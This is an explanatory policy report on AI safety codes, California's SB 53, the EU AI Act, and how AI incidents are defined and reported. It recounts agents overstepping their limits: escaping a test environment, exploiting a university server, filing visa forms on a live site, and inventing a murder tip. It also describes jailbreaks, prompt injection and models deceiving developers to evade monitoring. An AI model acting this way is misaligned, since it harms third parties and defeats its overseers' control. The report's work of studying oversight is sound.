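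Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

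A signatory can leave the code at any time, and when the AI Office updates the text, signatories can choose whether to sign the new version. These are weaknesses, but a company that leaves loses the simpler way to show compliance with the Act and must still meet all its duties under it.

The European Commission has held its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 and has been cautious about using them. It says its first choice is to hold technical discussions with developers, and it can use formal powers if those aren't enough. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Politics may matter as much as staffing. When the Commission announced an €890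 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

Most leading Western developers have signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The European Commission now lists 21, including Anthropic, and notes that some signatures take time to appear. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list includes none of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

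Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If he is right about the scope, refusing makes sense for Meta, because the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act.

### California's law on developers' own frameworks

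California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. In the Act, the legislature observed that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The Act therefore made the frameworks compulsory and left most of their content to the companies.

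According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, a company must write, publish and comply with a framework if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the dangers of models it runs only in-house. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

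One company might promise a month of outside testing and another a week, and each would break the law only by falling short of its own promise. A company must review its framework every year and can change what it promises, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows the framework.

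Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. Their reports matter because outsiders usually can't tell from reading a framework whether the company followed it.

The maximum fine is small for a large company. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the EU Act. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue, although a prosecutor might find several violations in a single release. The investigation and the publicity would probably hurt a company of this size more than the fine.

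A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the state can punish a developer for missing a precise target, the developer's lawyers may prefer a vague one. The EU code has less of this problem because independent experts wrote it, though developers still set their own risk thresholds.

### The allegation against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned a vague sentence in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was this capable, but took the cautious view because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

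Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating triggers several safeguards, including protection against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work during internal use. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without that protection and so broke its own framework, which also violated California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading and was confident that it had complied.

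OpenAI's defence is in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The company wrote that it had recently noticed an ambiguity in the framework, which could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of every model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant only models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

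Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, and should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

The system card gives the critics some support. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been an adequate safeguard if the framework had required one. And it reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. That makes OpenAI's conclusion look less secure, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy, since the testers may have guided the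 model.

OpenAI might have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. The law has an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A sincere misreading could therefore still be a violation, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The same safeguard came up again in July, after two other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, which seems to count as long-range autonomy even on OpenAI's reading. Critics also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not answer specific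 questions about this but promised a technical report, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Even the head of the Midas Project conceded that the definition of Critical was open to dispute.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). By then the state had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and later that month it served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The November lawsuit followed, and the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled and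 endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke its framework in February.

### The case for keeping codes voluntary

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can write laws, and that developers should work out the rules because they understand the technology better than officials do. They also expect developers to follow those rules without legal penalties, because developers want to protect their reputations and avoid stricter regulation. If all of this is true, a binding law adds cost and delay but not much safety.

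Legislatures move more slowly than AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Wang and colleagues write that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and keep the same practices across several countries.

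Voluntary codes also go out of date. The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the leading ones of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that only matched them could have released a very capable model outside the commitments. Canada's code, a stopgap from 2023, is still in place. Legislatures can leave the details to documents that are easier to revise, as the EU and California both did. Defenders of voluntary codes can fairly reply that these laws still contain numbers that will become outdated, such as the 10^26 threshold in SB 53. A state department must review that threshold every year but can only recommend changing it. This is a good argument for keeping technical details out of statutes, but it does little to show that companies shouldn't be made to keep their promises.

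Outside testers can find weaknesses in a model even though its developer knows more about it than anyone else. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the institute's testers found a way around its safeguards in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts at each request, their method succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests.

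OpenAI invited the testers in voluntarily, but a company with something to hide could decline to. A developer also profits from a release, so it may be a poor judge of whether its own evidence is good enough. One way to use developers' expertise without relying on their word is the division of labour that Ziosi and colleagues favour, in which companies design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it.

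**Reputation and the threat of regulation.** Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them using what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

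A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories mostly don't develop models, so actual security was probably better than 17% suggests. The study can't establish whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

Defenders of voluntary codes can point out that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. This may be because reputational pressure works on the companies with the most to lose, or because large companies publish more documents.

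The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, gathered public material and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded the companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The institute's best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-.

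Whether a developer had signed the EU code was a poor guide to its grade in the index. Mistral signed the whole code and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The index covers much more than the code does, and its evidence dates from before the Commission could impose fines, so its grades don't measure the code's legal force. But a customer could have learned little about a developer's safety practices from the Commission's list of signatories.

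The same index has evidence that companies abandon promises that could lose them business. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. Concern for reputation is least likely to make a company keep this kind of promise, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that don't. A defender of the weaker pledges could argue that a conditional promise is at least more honest than an unconditional one that no company would keep. SB 53 would still allow such a retreat if the company published the change and its reasons.

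The threat of regulation has a better record. The index also found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Defenders of voluntary codes would predict this, although by then the threat had become an enacted law with a deadline. In October 2026, developers were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out, and Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that formal investigations of the industry were increasing at the time. This legal pressure will make the new framework hard to judge too, because if the companies become more careful, the investigations may be the reason.

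## What counts as an AI incident

Before an office can collect reports of AI incidents, it has to decide which events count, and official definitions differ. The Anthropic model that filed 20 visa applications on a live US government site didn't injure anyone or break into any system. This is probably not an incident under a definition based on harm, but it probably is under one based on whether an AI agent went beyond its operator's limits. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the laws and guidance since then haven't produced one.

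### From hazard to serious incident

Most definitions use four concepts, which are stages a single problem can pass through. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to an AI incident. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a *serious incident* is one in which the harm was severe, such as a death.

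The hospital triage tool from the earlier example can illustrate each stage. The hazard exists from the day the company trains the tool on records in which chest pain is the main sign of a heart attack. Wei and Heim call the next stage a *situation*, which begins when the hazard meets the outside world, here when a hospital switches the tool on. If the tool ranks a diabetic woman too low and a nurse moves her up within a minute, that is a near miss. If she waits three hours and her heart suffers some damage, it is an incident, and if she dies, it is a serious incident. A problem can also skip stages, since the first patient the tool ranks too low might die.

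Most of the confusion over what counts as an AI incident concerns near misses. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) count them as hazards and use "incident" only for actual harm. Wei and Heim count them as incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA give them a separate category, for events that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident without becoming one. If an office recorded 50 cases of harm and 450 near misses last year, it could accurately report either 50 incidents or 500, depending on the definition. Totals from two countries therefore can't be meaningfully compared without checking whether each one counts near misses.

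The OECD paper also defines a category beyond serious incidents, the *AI disaster*, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

### Four kinds of definition

The OECD defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI site, experts and officials deliberated for more than 18 months before settling on the wording.

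Perset and Aranda's clarifications widen the definition. Health includes mental health, property includes a company's money and reputation, and use includes deliberate misuse. Training a model can also count, for example if the developer infringes copyright in the process. The definition has no minimum amount of harm, so an AI billing system that wrongly charges a customer €5 has technically caused an AI incident.

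The EU's AI Act defines only serious incidents, and does so with a list of serious harms. The list looks much like the OECD's, partly because the OECD drew on a draft of the Act. Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
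- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" makes the second item narrow. If an AI system shut down a city's trains for two days and engineers then restored full service, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The item on fundamental rights is wider because it doesn't include the word "serious".

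Several US states instead list dangerous events, which they call "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 lists four. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, the law's term for a risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can count before anyone has been harmed. A company's engineers can see fairly clearly from such a list what to look for, but it includes only the dangers that legislators thought of.

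NIST, NSA and CISA define a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. These measures may be explicit or implicit. An incident may happen during development, testing or use, and counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies don't define "significant", and they leave a scale of severity to future work.

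### The AI as the source of the event

Cybersecurity officials already had a definition of an incident, in which a computer system or some information is the target. The three agencies explain that in a control incident, the AI system is the source. If thieves copy a model's weights from a company's server, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model did not cause the theft.

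One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. The university would regard this as a cybersecurity incident because its server was the target, and it needs to repair the script. Anthropic would regard it as a control incident and needs to find out why its model responded to a broken tool by running commands on someone else's server.

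Other control incidents involve no hacking. An agent might move a robot arm without authorisation, make a payment or contact a stranger. Wei and Heim cite a case in which AI accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Such events need not involve an outside attacker, so a security team that looks only for intruders could miss them.

### Actions nobody ordered

A control incident must also be *uninstructed*, meaning neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. For example, an attacker might hide text on a web page telling any AI agent that reads it to forward its user's emails. If an agent obeys, the agencies treat its action as instructed. They do the same if someone has deliberately built a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) into the model.

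This distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. If an agent forwards emails because of hidden text, its developer needs to make it better at ignoring strangers' instructions. If the agent forwards them because it decided this was the quickest way to finish its task, a filter for hidden text won't help. An office that put both cases in one category would have trouble telling whether either problem was getting worse.

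Cases are harder to classify when the agent goes beyond the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might use the hidden text to tell the agent to forward a file, and the agent, finding the file locked, might break into another account to get it. The agencies say only that attacker-directed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room to classify the break-in separately.

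The operator's instructions can also be unclear. Anthropic's false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that they didn't rule out submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe the perpetrator.

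The model's action is better read as breaking an implicit limit, because any sensible operator would forbid inventing evidence in a murder case. It could also be called an instructed action, since Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on web pages. The word "implicit" is meant to cover cases like this one, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the operator, who can decide after the event what the limits were.

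Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with models that hacked during its tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute said it hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. Its researchers were also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Uncertainty about what the agent believed doesn't affect how the event is classified under the federal definition, which depends on what the humans told the agent and what the agent did. An office can usually establish both from records. If the definition had required the agent to have bad intentions, the institute couldn't have said whether an incident had taken place.

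### Five hard cases

The table shows how each definition would probably apply to five cases. It covers only whether each case fits each definition, because a duty to report depends on other conditions, such as the type of system and the size of the company.

| Case | OECD (harm done) | EU AI Act (serious harms) | California (dangerous events) | NIST, NSA and CISA (breach of limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
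| Biased hiring tool | Incident | Serious incident, if it breaches EU equality law | No | No |
| Chatbot linked to a user's suicide | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | No | Probably not |
| Deepfake fraud | Incident | Arguable | No | No |
| Jailbroken model, no harm yet | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Visa applications | Hazard | No | No | Probably yes |

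Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist applicants, and the software favours men because most of the employer's past recruits were men. This violates women's right to equal treatment, so it fits the OECD definition and very likely the EU's. It isn't a control incident under the federal definition, because the tool did what its operator set it up to do. The federal definition has little to do with most people's experience of AI going wrong.

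The death of a chatbot user is clearly serious enough to meet the OECD and EU definitions, but whether the chatbot caused it would be disputed. California's list covers a single death only if it involves stolen weights or loss of control of a frontier model. A control incident requires an agent that takes significant actions, so a chatbot that only produces text wouldn't normally qualify, however terrible the text.

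Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped criminals carry out. In a typical deepfake fraud, criminals imitate a finance director's face and voice on a video call and tell an employee to transfer money. The OECD definition clearly includes such fraud because it covers financial loss and deliberate misuse. The EU text is less clear. It doesn't state whether money counts as property, and its phrase "incident or malfunctioning" is an awkward description of an AI system that worked exactly as its users wanted. Under the federal definition, whether the fraud counts depends on what the criminals instructed the system to do.

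A *jailbreak* is a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and the company suspended both for all users. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that this followed a warning from Amazon researchers, who found a possible jailbreak in Fable that let them extract information about security flaws in software.

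Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. If that is right, the jailbreak was barely a hazard, since it gave an attacker almost nothing new, but it was a serious one if the same technique would also have worked for dangerous requests. Either way, it would not be an incident under any of the four definitions, although the government's response took two leading models offline.

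Officials evidently still want to hear about such events. Hoefer points out that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, looks at a broad range of incidents, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while the three agencies' document covers the narrower case in which the model itself crosses a boundary.

A State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said that the model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. According to the task force, the company had discovered that week's reported incidents in late September, so the first application had gone unnoticed for about four months.

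The case fits the federal definition well. The model was supposed to work on a practice copy of the site, nobody told it to use the real one, and no attacker was involved. The only serious doubt is whether the action was "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. But the agencies treat impact as one measure of an incident's severity, alongside what the agent did. Filing forms with a government on a site the agent was not supposed to use seems significant enough, even if nobody reads them.

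Harm is harder to find under the OECD definition, since the department processed none of the applications. The event was still a hazard, because a model that had filled in complete applications under real people's names could have caused those people trouble the next time they tried to enter the United States.

The task force called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" is a stronger word than any of the definitions use, and fraud normally involves an intention to deceive. The published facts of the visa case suggest that the model was trying to finish its task and used the wrong website, which was unauthorized but probably not fraudulent.

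### When the cause is doubtful

Suppose a man who has had depression for years talks to a chatbot every night for two months and then kills himself. In those conversations, the chatbot sometimes gave him a helpline number and sometimes agreed that his family would be better off without him. He had also lost his job and stopped his treatment.

Nobody can know whether he would have lived without the chatbot. If the definition covered only deaths that an AI system *caused*, the company could honestly decide that this one didn't count, and no official would ever see the conversations. If it covers deaths to which an AI system *contributed*, the company has an easier question to answer, which is whether the chatbot made his death more likely. There is at least good reason to think it did. An office that collected 30 such cases might notice that most involved very long conversations, a pattern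 it couldn't have seen in a single case.

The OECD and EU texts do much the same with the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to". The wording of California's law varies. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass harm, but it counts loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury.

With the hiring tool, the doubt is about which individuals were harmed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 180 of the women. If it had shortlisted women at the same rate as men, about 120 more of them would have made the list. The tool almost certainly harmed somebody, but no one can say which 120 of the 820 rejected women would have been shortlisted. Someone who required a named victim and a proven cause would not count this as an incident. There is also no obvious moment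 when the incident occurred, so it helps that the OECD definition includes a "series of events".

Human decisions often come between the AI system and the harm. In the deepfake fraud, criminals chose to steal, and an employer may have let one person approve a huge transfer. In the triage example, the hospital might have been short of nurses. An investigator should record these causes, but the AI system still contributed to the harm. If an office excluded every event in which a person also made a mistake, it would have very few records.

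The phrase "contributed to" needs a limit. If a man planning a burglary uses an AI system to translate a bus timetable, the translation contributes to the burglary in some sense. A reasonable test is whether the AI system made the harm noticeably more likely or worse than it would have been with ordinary alternatives. The translation fails this test because he could have used a dictionary. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its defence in the jailbreak case, arguing that other models could already find the same flaws.

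An incident reporting office can record that an AI system contributed to a death without finding the company liable. Courts need a stricter standard of causation because they decide who pays damages. An office that used the courts' standard would have to wait years before recording the death, while other people went on using the same system.

### Too wide and too narrow

A definition that is too broad produces more reports than anyone can read. If a chatbot has 50 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 contains advice that does someone slight harm, that product alone accounts for 500 incidents a day. A report about a dangerous new failure could sit unread among thousands of reports about minor harms. Companies might also monitor their systems less closely so that they have fewer incidents to report.

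It is even harder to limit what counts as a hazard, because almost any AI system could "plausibly" lead to some harm. Perset and Aranda partly address this by explaining that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, not just AI models in general. An office could use a report describing which patients a model's training data left out, but not a report that "this model might give bad medical advice."

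Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, extend the OECD's definition by adding deepfakes, misinformation, unforeseen behaviour and threats to national sovereignty to the list of harms. Some of these are better described as possible causes of harm. For example, a film studio that makes an actor look younger with his consent has produced a deepfake without harming anyone. Raju and Ravindran presumably don't want such cases reported, but their definition doesn't clearly exclude them. "Threats to sovereignty" is also vague enough that an official could apply it to political speech the government dislikes. The advantage of their list is that it would cover a fake video of a politician before anyone had shown what damage it did.

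If the definition of an incident is too narrow, an office has nothing to learn from until people have died. None of Anthropic's October cases, including the visa applications, the police tip and the university server, appears to fit California's list. They are worth reporting even though they were minor and California's law is about catastrophes, because Anthropic found a pattern in them. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that most were forms of "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Twenty incomplete visa forms are not very alarming, but the same habit would be alarming in an agent that controls a power station, and it is best to discover it while the consequences are still trivial.

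The federal definition can be too narrow in another way, because it depends on limits that each operator sets for itself. A company that gives its agents 40 strict rules will record more incidents than one that gives them four, even if the agents behave identically. Counting implicit limits only partly solves this, since a company that is careless about writing rules is also less likely to notice when its agents break an unwritten one. An official who compared the two companies' totals might wrongly judge the less careful company to be safer.

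An office can use different definitions for different purposes. Perset and Aranda intend theirs to let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. A government could require reports only for a short list of grave events and still accept voluntary reports of near misses and hazards. It would help if the reporting form recorded separately what harm occurred, which limits the AI system broke, and who, if anyone, told it to break them. Officials could then apply any of the four definitions to the reports, and would still have the records if they later decided their first definition was bad.

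## Which incidents developers must report by law

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require some AI developers to report some incidents. These requirements are narrower than the broad definitions of an AI incident, because each law limits who must report and usually requires serious harm. Most of the AI agent incidents that made the news in 2026 seem to have fallen outside California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force that year.

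| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | The developer | Serious incident, as the Act defines it | National regulator, within 2 to 15 days | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | The developer | Serious incident; the EU code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
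| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same four | DIGIT, a new state agency, within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
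| White House demand (October 2026; not a law) | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Federal government, immediately | None specified |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same four triggers as California and New York.

### The European Union

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

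The Act classes some systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. If a high-risk system is involved in a serious incident, its developer must tell the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products) in the country where the incident happened. The developer must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that doesn't have all the facts by then can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

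Emergency triage tools are on the Act's list, so this duty would apply to the company in the earlier hospital example if its tool contributed to a patient's death. Suppose the hospital works this out on 1 March. It must immediately inform the company and then the regulator, and if the company hears that same day, it has until 11 March at the latest. (If the tool also counts as a medical device, most of its incidents go through the EU's separate rules for medical devices.)

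This duty has little practical effect yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine them for failing to do so. The Act's deadline for them is "without undue delay", with no number of days. The EU code gives signatories firm limits for a first report:

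- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to require a report. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that three weeks was fast enough in its circumstances, but the AI Office would probably compare it with the companies that signed.

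### The three state laws

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or damage on an enormous scale, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

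The reporting duty covers every company that has trained a model above the law's computing threshold, even if its revenue is below $500 million. The fines apply only to companies with revenue above that amount, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report faces little penalty.

The report can be very short. AGORA's text of the law lists four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

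California also requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has a confidential portal for both kinds of submission. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

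Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. A developer's lawyers can therefore use one checklist for all three states. But if California's definition doesn't cover an event, the other two definitions don't cover it either.

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find an incident that a company had failed to report or had never noticed.

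### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the move a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

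The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement did not specify penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Such an obligation normally needs a statute. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A bill to create such a duty was before Congress but hadn't passed.

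The administration's next steps also look more like persuasion than law. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day were voluntary. President Trump had called a self-policing agreement that company leaders signed in September "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the administration's accord with the companies nonbinding. In December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

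A developer that hides an incident from the White House might avoid a fine but still lose a great deal. The federal government buys AI systems and controls exports, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two of its leading models offline.

California law could also make the demand legally binding. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. Michael's process could in principle become binding on companies that opt for it, if he writes it down and makes it strict enough.

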